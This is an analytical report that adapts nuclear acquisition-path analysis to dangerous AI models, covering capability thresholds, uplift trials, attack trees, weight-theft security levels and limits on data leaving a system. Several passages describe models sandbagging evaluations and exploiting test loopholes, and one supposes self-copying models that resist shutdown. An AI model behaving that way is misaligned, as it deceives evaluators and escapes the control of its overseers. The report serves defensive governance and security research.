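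In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved version of its weights) took over the network in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With only ten runs, 3 successes are consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and 6 successes with 26 to 88 per cent, so the gap between the two checkpoints could be luck. However, the newer one also completed a second AISI network that the earlier one had failed to complete, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, also considers the later version much stronger. Epoch AI attributes some of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview to people having tested different versions. An actor might obtain either set of weights under the same name, so a model's name is not enough to identify an endpoint.

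These scores could overstate the danger. The simulated network has no active defenders, the model starts with access to it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

They could also understate it. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, and in April the model was still improving as it approached that limit. McFadyen and colleagues, who used the newer checkpoint, found that its progress levelled off sooner, at a high number of steps. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens for a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, to keep results comparable over time, and accepts that this cap makes the models look weaker than they are. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length of task at which they start to fail.

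Three takeovers prove that the model can take over this network with these tools and this budget, but failure would prove much less, because another user might have better tools, more computing power or more patience. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers. A test therefore gives a lower bound on capability. A model can also fail by chance. With a true success rate of 26 per cent, it would still fail ten runs in a row about one time in twenty.

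Testers can usually raise the lower bound by trying harder. That may not work on a model that recognises the test and deliberately does badly (known as sandbagging). *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) treats this as a threat to the validity of capability tests. As the title indicates, larger models rely less on the format of a question and more on its context, so rewording the questions to look like ordinary requests may not be enough to hide the test. An actor who had the weights could try to train the model to stop sandbagging and, if that worked, would have a more capable model than the testers reported.

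Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests. This makes a pass less reliable even as a lower bound, because a model that can reach the right answer by a shortcut may pass without having the ability the testers wanted to measure. Testers have to read through what the model did before they can count the success.

### Developers' own thresholds

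Developers also describe dangerous capability in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability in areas such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It defines High capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as enough to create unprecedented new ones.

Each area has a more specific test. According to the text quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a Critical model in cybersecurity can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons separate help with known weapons (CB-1)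 from help with novel ones (CB-2).

These definitions are closer to the endpoint than a count of operations is, because they specify the harm and often the user. But someone still has to judge whether a model fits the description. OpenAI's scores on one kind of hacking exercise rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company then began planning as though every new model could reach High. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

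A developer can put a model in a high category because it has demonstrated the ability or because tests have failed to exclude it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added protections to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. Counting every such model as past the endpoint would probably give too high a total.

Commercial pressure, by contrast, favours a lower category, because a higher one brings extra costs and the company that pays them also decides where its model belongs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, and that the company was rewriting its framework after Astra came near the Critical level. There may be good reasons to revise a framework at that point, since experience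 with a real model can expose vague wording, but the same label may then change meaning from one year to the next.

### Uplift trials

Uplift is how much better an actor does with a model than with the actor's other resources. The most direct way to measure it is to give two similar groups of people the same task and let only one group use the model.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and set them five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a virus not known to cause disease. Participants had eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory, but were trained only in safety and, for four hours, in using AI. The researchers randomly assigned 76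 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were turned off.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). There was no statistically significant difference in any single task either, though 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group.

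The models may still have made a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small disadvantage and a large benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that they tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group.

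The trial measured whether users could act on the models' output, which is the last condition of the endpoint and one that written tests leave out. The models did very well on written biology tests, in some cases better than experts, and those scores alone would have suggested a much bigger effect than the trial found. But participants often could not get reliable help from them. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

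Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Better-trained users might have got more out of the same models, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared. But a real attacker would not start with a stocked laboratory and a task divided into separate parts. The results also concern novices, so they do not show what a model would add to a team that already knew how to do the work.

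### Absolute and relative thresholds

To use any of these substitutes, someone must decide how much capability is too much. Under an absolute threshold, a model is dangerous if it gives an actor enough help to cause mass harm. Under a relative threshold, it is dangerous if it makes the actor more capable than the defenders. A model can cross one threshold without crossing the other, as these hypothetical cases show.

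| | Ahead of defenders | Not ahead of defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough for mass harm** | It finds flaws in power-grid software that the operators' own tools miss. | It could help someone attack the grid, but the operators have used the same model to fix the flaws it finds. |
| **Not enough for mass harm** | It breaks into small businesses in ways their security tools miss, with limited losses. | It writes scam emails that existing filters catch. |

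The top right case is past the absolute threshold only if we judge the model against the grid as it was before the repairs. A relative threshold takes the repairs into account, so defenders can move a model back below it without changing the weights. Shah and colleagues list this kind of repair among their measures against misuse. Developers could use AI to fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly, before attackers have the same capability. The length of a path then also matters because repairs take time. If an actor needs two years to obtain a model and the operators need one year to repair what it can attack, the model may no longer be useful when the actor gets it.

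Biology gives defenders less of this advantage. A health agency with the same model as an attacker would still need time to develop, test and distribute a vaccine, so an absolute threshold is probably safer there. OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry is in effect absolute, because it compares the model with the tools of 2021. A model that gives novices enough help by that standard will still do so however good other tools become. If OpenAI compared each model with current tools instead, every capable model that became widely available would make the next one seem less dangerous.

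### Is capability too continuous for a threshold?

Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, while that of AI is continuous. Even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms a state's position, so it makes sense to ask whether a state has one. The value of AI, like that of engines or electricity, depends on how well it performs. They allow that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, but they consider this unproven. On their view, a line between dangerous and safe models would misrepresent a gradual change.

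A good reply is that nuclear planning also draws lines through gradual changes. Uranium enriched to 19 per cent is hardly different from uranium enriched to 21 per cent, but the IAEA's significant quantity, counted in uranium-235, is three times as large for the first as for the second. The agency uses these figures to plan inspections, and they work for that purpose even though the material doesn't change suddenly at the line. OpenAI similarly describes its framework as a guide for identifying progress and planning what to do about it. In December 2026 its leaders went further and proposed industry-wide limits on capability that developers could adjust as safety methods improved, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

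The reply has a limit, because the nuclear figures are based on the physical fact that too little fissile material cannot produce an explosion. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists adds that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, such as enriching uranium to bomb grade, while AI has none. Nothing in a model changes at 10²⁵ operations, so an AI threshold is easier to put in the wrong place, and a developer should not treat a model just below it as harmless.

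Horowitz and Kahn also discuss the value of AI to a state across all its uses, whereas an acquisition path ends at help with a particular weapon. Success at a single project can be close to all or nothing even if capability grows smoothly. Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of AISI's simulated attack on average and never took over the network. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has the same independent chance of completing each of the 32 steps. With a 90 per cent chance per step, it would finish the attack about 3 per cent of the time. That rises to 19 per cent with a 95 per cent chance per step, and to 72 per cent with a 99 per cent chance. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can often retry a failed one. But a model that finishes one run in five would need only a fairly small gain in reliability to finish most of them, which is a reason to set the threshold well below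 the level at which attacks usually succeed.

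## Which routes lead to a dangerous model?

Like the nuclear network, a map of the routes to an AI model consists of nodes joined by edges. It needs five nodes:

- chips and data, the inputs to training
- a base model, here meaning weights that the actor holds but that fall below the capability threshold
- outputs of a strong model, such as answers collected from a hosted service
- closed weights above the threshold, which somebody else holds
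- a usable model above the threshold, in the actor's hands and without working protections

An actor with chips and data can train a base model, or go straight to a usable one if it has enough of both. Further training, better tools, more computing power per answer, or distillation, in which the actor trains the base model on a stronger model's outputs, may raise a base model above the threshold. An actor that steals closed weights has a usable model once it has dealt with any refusals the model learned in fine-tuning. Published weights give the actor either a base model or a usable one, depending on how capable the model is.

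The map also contains a loop, because an actor can use one model to help build a better one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues for restraining some weaker systems because they could speed up the development of dangerous successors. Nuclear fuel cycles also have loops, when reprocessed fuel goes back into a reactor. Mummah (2025) adapted a fuel-cycle simulator to acquisition path analysis in a dissertation, and had to write extra code to handle loops because the standard search never revisits a node. Without a similar addition, a search of the AI map would miss routes in which an actor starts with a weak model and improves it in several rounds.

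### Sorting the routes into the nuclear classes

The table sets some of Mummah's hypothetical examples of the four classes of nuclear step beside possible AI counterparts.

| Class | Nuclear example | AI counterpart | Edge on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | A shipment of fresh fuel never arrives | An outsider steals a developer's weights, or an employee takes them | Closed weights to usable model |
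| Misuse of a declared facility | A reactor declared as shut down keeps running | A company secretly trains a model on a lawful cluster | Chips and data to base or usable model |
| | | A licensed host uses its copy for a forbidden purpose | Closed weights to usable model |
| Undeclared import | A state secretly receives enriched uranium from another | A foreign holder hands over a copy of the weights | Closed weights to usable model |
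| Clandestine processing | A state builds a reprocessing cell and does not declare it | An actor trains a model in a hidden data centre | Chips and data to base or usable model |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests how inspectors might notice some of these routes. A major AI company that claimed to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations would look suspicious, and inspectors could check declared data centres for hidden rooms. Training spread over many small sites would be harder to find by inspection, though a whistleblower could still report it. An actor can also import undeclared chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that chips, unlike nuclear material, are not radioactive, so passive detectors at a border would not pick them up.

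All four classes assume that the actor is breaking a commitment. Allen and colleagues encountered this issue when they extended path analysis to states that already have nuclear weapons. If no agreement forbids such a state from making fissile material at an undeclared plant, doing so is not cheating, and clandestine processing drops out of the model. They would keep other permitted activities in the network but set the probability of detecting them to zero, since nobody needs to monitor them.

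AI developers have no general duty to declare their training runs or model copies to an international inspectorate, so an actor can take many of the steps toward a dangerous model without breaking such a commitment. Analysts should still include those steps, because a group that trained or downloaded its model legally can use it for a weapon just as a thief can.

Three other routes fit none of the classes. One is open publication, where nobody diverts anything and the person who downloads the model may be doing what the developer intended.

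In distillation, an actor collects a stronger model's answers, perhaps as an ordinary paying customer, and trains another model on them. This combines misuse of a service with training that may be secret. The stronger model's weights never leave their holder, so an inspector who counted copies of that model would find nothing wrong. Gomes lists distillation as a separate threat and suggests watermarks and model fingerprints among the countermeasures.

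In the last route, a model copies itself. Barnett describes future systems that could acquire computing resources, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Nuclear material can't do anything comparable. Self-copying completes an acquisition path only if someone seeking a weapon gains control of a copy, or if analysts count the model itself as the actor. Barnett also notes that some systems might spread widely while being far from able to cause large-scale harm. Those systems would not reach the endpoint.

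### Why a chain of steps is not enough

A nuclear path can be a simple chain because the same material passes through every step. An actor seeking an AI model has to meet all four conditions of the endpoint (weights, hardware, no working protections and skill), in any order. An analyst who tracked only the weights would count a thief as successful even if he had no hardware to run them on.

Computer security has a notation for such cases. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, wanted a way to model threats against computer systems. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at its root and breaks the goal down into branches. Where branches meet at an "or", any one of them is enough. Where they meet at an "and", the attacker needs them all. The theft route might look like this:

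- Use a stolen model for weapons work (**and**)
  - Get the weights (**or**)
    - An outsider steals them
    - An employee takes them
    - An earlier thief passes on a copy
  - Get hardware to run them (**or**)
    - Own the chips
    - Rent the chips
  - Have no working protections in the way
  - Have the skill to use the model's help (**or**)
    - Already have an expert
    - Recruit one

If the branches are independent, the probability at an "and" is the product of the branch probabilities. At an "or", it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, the chance that at least one branch succeeds. Suppose the three ways of getting the weights have chances of 5, 5 and 2 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 12 per cent. If the chances of meeting the other three conditions are 80, 90 and 30 per cent, the whole route has about a 2.5 per cent chance of success.

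Stopping every theft by employees would reduce the actor's chance of success to about 1.5 per cent, because two ways of getting the weights would remain. Denying the actor all hardware would reduce it to zero. These numbers are invented, and real branches are rarely independent. A government that can break into a leading developer probably has chips and experts as well, so multiplying average probabilities would understate its chances.

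Mummah's software can search for a cut-vertex, a node that lies on every path in a set. Inspectors who watched that node would cover all of those paths. On the AI map, chips look like the best candidate, since anyone who holds a model needs them to run it. But Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run, so watching chips would cover the training routes far better than the others.

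### Which routes are open to whom?

Schneier argues that "security" means little without an answer to "Secure from whom?" An acquisition path likewise has to be assessed for a specific actor, because a route that is easy for one actor may be impossible for another.

*Introducing a Digitized IAEA Acquisition Path Analyses* reports that the IAEA requested reference material to help it assess whether a state could complete each step, and that Idaho National Laboratory has been producing documents on the plutonium path since 2019. The closest work on AI deals with theft. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at RAND, studied how attackers could obtain a developer's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, reports that they identified 38 distinct methods of attack. They estimated how feasible each would be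 for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced state operations.

The next table applies the same idea to the whole map. Its entries are rough judgements, and hosted access appears for comparison.

| Route | Major state | State with few chips | Criminal group | Lone expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | Plausible | Only with outside help | Implausible | Implausible |
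| Steal closed weights | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible against a weakly protected holder | Mainly as an insider |
| Get a copy from another holder | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Possible, with the right contacts |
| Distil a stronger model | Plausible | Plausible for smaller models | Plausible for smaller models | Plausible for small models |
| Download published weights | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
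| Use a hosted model | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |

The first row reflects how unevenly computing power is spread. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China has about 15 per cent. Smuggling can narrow the gap a little. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and which the US Department of Justice broke up. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. By Barnett's estimate, this would be too few to train a frontier model but far more than an actor needs to run one.

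Nuclear history gives analysts reason not to rule out a route just because a state lacks the resources for it. *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025) examines why ten states each chose uranium, plutonium or both. Access to uranium affected the choice in only one case. Relations with other governments and with proliferation networks mattered far more. France, for example, supplied the facilities at Israel's Dimona site, and India made its first weapons-grade plutonium using a research reactor from Canada. A state with few chips might similarly train a model in an ally's data centre, so analysts need to consider its allies as well as its own equipment.

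More resources don't always make a route easier. An employee with authorised access to the weights may be better placed to take them than a foreign intelligence service. Actors can also work together. A criminal group that can't use a model itself could steal it for a government that can, and analysts who assessed the two separately might rule out the route for both.

Routes excluded as implausible may also become plausible as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a training run of fixed length needs 10,000 chips now, a run of the same length for the same capability would need about 1,100 chips after two years at the lower rate, and three at the higher rate. The estimates are too far apart to predict when a criminal group will be able to train a dangerous model.

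### Why the state is the wrong unit

The IAEA analyses states because states sign safeguards agreements and can admit inspectors to the reactors and enrichment plants on their territory. Analysing smugglers and terrorists requires a different method. *Controlling Threats to Nuclear Security* offers a smuggling pathway model, which addresses the danger from hostile groups as well as from states looking for a shortcut.

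For AI models, private actors are central to the problem, because companies hold most of the closed weights and anyone can hold a published model. A path can also cross several borders. A developer might train a model in one country and have it hosted in another, and a criminal group based in a third might steal it and run it on chips rented in a fourth. Reviewing each country separately could miss the path, because each country would contain only part of it.

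For routes that copy an existing model, it makes more sense to start from the model. Analysts would list the known holders of each model above the threshold and ask which actors could get a copy from each holder. This does not work for training routes, because the model does not exist yet. The state remains a reasonable unit of analysis for those routes, at least while training a frontier model takes large data centres that a government can locate and inspect.

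### Getting the capability without the weights

An analysis confined to weights would leave out an important possibility, that an actor may not need to hold the model. A hosted service runs the model on its own hardware, often for a small fee, so the actor has to get past the protections and act on the answers. The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used closed models in this way. *AI Emergency Preparedness* describes three imagined emergencies, including one in which users get around a public model's protections to develop biological weapons without stealing anything.

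As Hendrycks and colleagues note, the provider can still cut off customers who misuse the service. This could end a long cyber campaign if it needs the model every day, but it helps less if the customer needed only a few answers about a laboratory method and already has them.

The value of a stolen copy depends on what an actor can already get from a hosted model. If the hosted model provides the help the actor wants, stealing the weights adds little beyond secrecy and access that nobody can cut off. A stolen copy is much more valuable when strong protections on the hosted model block that help. Improving those protections could therefore make theft more attractive to some actors, which is a reason to improve the security of the weights at the same time.

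### How complete is the list?

Nuclear analysts can work from a catalogue, the IAEA's Physical Model, which has a volume for each step of the fuel cycle and a chapter for each type of process within it. Reed and Feldman (2021), in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA*, say that it describes all possible steps and the pathways through them. It also lists equipment, materials and techniques that could reveal each process, and rates each indicator as strong, medium or weak according to how specific it is to that process. Reed and Feldman warn that without this shared reference, each group of analysts might invent its own description of the fuel cycle.

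Even this catalogue can only describe known processes. Reed and Feldman also find that it concentrates on industrial-scale plants and is less useful for research and construction, the stages when a secret programme might first become visible. Physics limits how much these gaps matter. IAEA training slides show two main routes to weapons-usable material, one through plutonium and one through highly enriched uranium. A new enrichment process would add an edge to the network, but it would still have to produce a material that inspectors already look for.

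For AI, there are only partial lists of routes, written for different purposes. Barnett's list has 15 pathways and a table of which ones cause or worsen others, but it concerns how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and several entries, such as lobbying by AI companies, are not ways of obtaining a model. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) names five trends that weaken existing controls: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralised processes and open weights. Barnett's pathways include self-copying models, which Gomes's table of threats omits, but not distillation, which Gomes covers.

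A list limited to weights would also omit the theft of know-how. RAND identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain a developer's algorithmic insights, the methods that make its training work. An actor who stole these would still have to train a model but might need far fewer chips.

Analysts can look for gaps by starting with categories that cover every case. An actor who gets weapons-relevant help from a model must be using a copy that somebody else runs, running its own copy of an existing model, or running a new model that it has made or altered. Every route, including any that nobody has thought of, falls into at least one of these categories. When analysts go on to list the specific ways of getting a copy or making a model, they have no comparable guarantee that the list is complete.

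Two teams could test those lower branches by working separately and comparing their results. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, multiplying the sizes of two independent samples and dividing by the overlap. If each team listed ten routes and eight were the same, the estimated total would be 10 × 10 / 8, or 12.5, and the teams would together have found 12. If only five were the same, the estimate would be 20, and they would have found 15. Teams that had read the same papers would probably overlook the same routes, so the true number could be higher.

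An AI catalogue would also need to be revised much more often than the nuclear one. IAEA staff and outside experts drafted the Physical Model in the late 1990s and, according to Reed and Feldman, updated only selected volumes in the mid-2000s. Someone listing AI routes in 2016 would have had no reason to include distilling a large language model through a public API, because no such service existed.

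## How could weights leave the organisation that holds them?

Many of the strongest models have closed weights, so an actor who wants to run one has to get a copy of the weights from somebody who holds them. An outsider can break into the holder's systems, or an employee can take a copy. A supplier or hosting company may have access that an attacker can use. The holder may also sell the weights, or hand them over because a government orders it to. A sufficiently capable model might copy its own weights to another machine.

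### Known leaks

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but weights have leaked in other ways. Nevo and colleagues, in their 2024 study for RAND, counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports they cite concern Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, which leaked in January 2024. Neither leak required breaking into the developer, because Meta had been giving LLaMA to approved researchers and Mistral had given its model to an early customer, whose employee it blamed for the leak.

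The lack of confirmed thefts is fairly weak evidence that none have happened. Nevo and colleagues note that most intrusions by persistent, well-resourced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief also copies the weights and leaves the original file in place, so the holder doesn't find anything missing.

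### Attackers and security levels

Nevo and colleagues sort attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC) by the people, time, money and existing access behind them. Each class has a matching security level (SL). An organisation at SL3, for example, should be able to stop most attacks up to class OC3.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation | Matching level |
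|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | One person with limited expertise, for days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, for weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, terrorist organisation or insider | Ten experienced professionals, for months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed group on a standard operation | 100 people, for a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
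| OC5 | Most capable state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, for years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

An insider falls into OC3 with far less money than the table lists, because legitimate access makes up for the smaller budget. States in the top two classes can also use infrastructure, legal cover and intercepted communications that the table's budget figures don't include.

A holder can reach SL1 mostly by using modern cloud services and sensible password rules. SL2 requires good industry practice throughout the organisation, with the weights kept on a limited number of monitored servers, but it does not cover insiders. At SL3, fewer people have access to the weights, and they must use software that makes copying difficult. SL4 moves the most important protections into hardware, on the assumption that a state can defeat ordinary software. At SL5, the holder keeps the weights on a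 completely isolated network, except for copies that serve customers. SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight.

Nevo and colleagues define security levels SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" thwart the attackers each level is meant to stop, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The experts they interviewed mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop anyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

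The study groups 38 attack methods into nine categories, including misuse of login details, physical entry, compromised suppliers and recruitment of staff. Experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Eight methods got the lowest score for the first three classes but a higher one for states, so a developer that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against these methods.

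These scores assume that the target has only SL1 security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The scores are therefore not probabilities of theft. Each score also describes a single operation, and ten independent operations with a 5 per cent chance each would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success.

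In an attack tree, the categories are mostly separate branches joined by "or", meaning an attacker needs only one of them to succeed. Nevo and colleagues therefore warn that spending more on defending against one doesn't make up for neglecting another. A holder with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee. It may detect a malicious insider through access logs, or by requiring two people to approve any sensitive operation. The experts agreed that insiders were a serious risk but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

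### Suppliers and hosting partners

An attacker who can't get into a developer's systems directly may be able to get in through the companies that supply its software and equipment. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, asked experts how attackers might steal the methods behind a model. The experts thought that even weak attackers could exploit the software supply chain, because AI developers rely heavily on open-source code that many people can contribute to. Tampering with hardware is harder. It usually takes physical access, a relationship with the manufacturer or a long-term presence, so it is mainly an option for states and well-resourced criminal groups. Holders can look for tampering by inspecting parts and testing a sample of chips before installing them.

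Hosting companies have more direct access. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that developers often serve their models from rented chips in other companies' data centres, where they control the software but not the servers or the connections between them. The finished weights stay in the chips' memory for long periods, and the developer cannot audit everyone who works in the building or rents the machines nearby. A dishonest technician at the host might therefore need fewer steps than a remote hacker to steal the weights, and the theft might not appear in the developer's logs.

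Confidential computing would reduce this exposure. It uses features of the chip to isolate a program and its data from whoever operates the machine. Jain and colleagues say that most models run without it, partly because it slows responses by roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Even when it is used, the weights are unencrypted in the chip's memory, where someone with physical access might still reach them. Jain and colleagues propose scrambling the layout of the weights in memory. They say this is meant to make theft harder, and it does not help if an attacker controls the server's operating system.

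### How secure are developers now?

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues wrote that no holder could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to a non-profit task force that also draws on security engineers from frontier developers. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to do so. Those dates imply that SL5 was still some way off when the draft appeared.

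The draft focuses on work that takes years, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chipmakers to change their designs. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, isolating the memory depends on a separate processor, and commercial chipmakers generally don't design against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

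Developers say less about the lower levels. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls in place for its most capable model, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. That sounds closest to SL3, but the company was describing its own standard, not claiming a RAND level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures in their lower levels, which concern protecting methods.

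In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops, though she expects this to become less common. RAND's SL2 benchmark requires holders to keep weights only on servers, so a developer that allowed laptop storage would fail that part of SL2, however good its other defences were.

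Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and other organisations what the field most needs to do. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Nevo and colleagues had recommended confidential computing and similar specialised hardware two years earlier, which suggests that progress has been slow. (Several of the people behind the agenda work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers.)

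A national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first. In the nuclear model, this would raise the penalty *b* instead of lowering the non-detection probability β. It would only work if the government could identify the thief, which may be difficult if the holder doesn't know about the theft.

### Limiting outbound traffic

The size of a frontier model gives its holder one advantage. Someone who steals a password needs to move only a few bytes, but the weights of a large model can take up a terabyte or more. If the holder limits how much data can leave the system, a thief needs a long time to send the whole file. A file of S bytes, sent at a permitted rate of r bytes per day, takes

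T = S/r

days. If the holder has an independent chance q of noticing the leak each day, the chance that it misses the leak throughout is (1 − q)ᵀ. The table shows the results for a one-terabyte model with q at 1 per cent. It assumes that the thief can use all of the permitted traffic.

| Permitted traffic per day | Time to send the weights | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 99% |
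| 100 GB | 10 days | 90% |
| 10 GB | 100 days | 37% |
| 1 GB | 1,000 days | 0.004% |

The limit works by giving the holder more time to notice the theft. If the holder never looks, q is zero and the thief eventually gets the weights. A slow theft may still make the model less commercially valuable to the thief, because it could be out of date by the time the last part arrives. But an outdated model may still be enough for a thief who wants help with a biological weapon.

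Thieves can also shorten the transfer time T. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut both the file size and T to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. Someone with access to ten data centres that each allow 10 GB a day could send 100 GB a day. A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, so the holder also needs physical checks.

The experts in the 2024 study argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and little burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal work. The burden depends largely on what the model is for. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 2 kilobytes, so a limit of 10 GB a day leaves room for nearly five million such answers. That would be plenty for a company's internal research but probably far too little for a popular chatbot.

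Compressing the model's answers can let the holder set a lower limit on outgoing data. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used language models to losslessly compress text from chatbot conversations to about a tenth of its size. At that ratio, the same 10 GB would carry nearly 50 million answers. Weights are generally harder to compress than text, so a lower limit would hinder a thief more than it would users.

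They also tested a more extreme approach, in which a strong model sends out only the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. A weaker model outside the protected system asks the questions and uses the replies to improve its own answer. On problems that only the stronger models had solved, this corrected between 7 and 72 per cent of the weaker model's mistakes, depending on the test. But on six of the eight tests, the result differed by less than five percentage points when the weaker model answered its own questions instead. The strong model also had the correct solution while replying, which it wouldn't have in normal use. For now, these results support having a model check its own work more than they support limiting a strong model's replies to customers to ten bits.

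Thiergart and colleagues centre their design on a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. The weights sit in enclaves, which are small isolated networks each housed in a single building, and the limit is so low that sending the weights out would take too long to be practical. Staff would have to use encrypted drives to move anything too large to send at that rate. The limit could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data during training. The design also assumes that the weights are much larger than the output users need, so it works less well for a small model with many users.

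### Checking the model's answers

An organisation that serves a model to the public can't cut its outgoing traffic to very little, and an attacker who controls one of its servers might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the answers for hidden data of this kind.

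A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software then picks one using a random number. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the holder can record. A second computer with the same weights, prompt and seed should therefore produce almost exactly the same answer, with small differences because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. The second computer works out how likely each token would be if the model had been run as recorded, and flags answers that differ too much. It can process a finished answer all at once, which is usually several times faster than generating one.

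A thief who wants to avoid detection can then use only the small differences that honest runs also produce. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, this left less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic available for hidden data. If f is the share of traffic that a thief can use, the time becomes

T = S/(fr)

With f at 0.005, stealing one terabyte at 1,000 GB a day would take 200 days instead of one. With a limit of 10 GB a day as well, it would take about 55 years.

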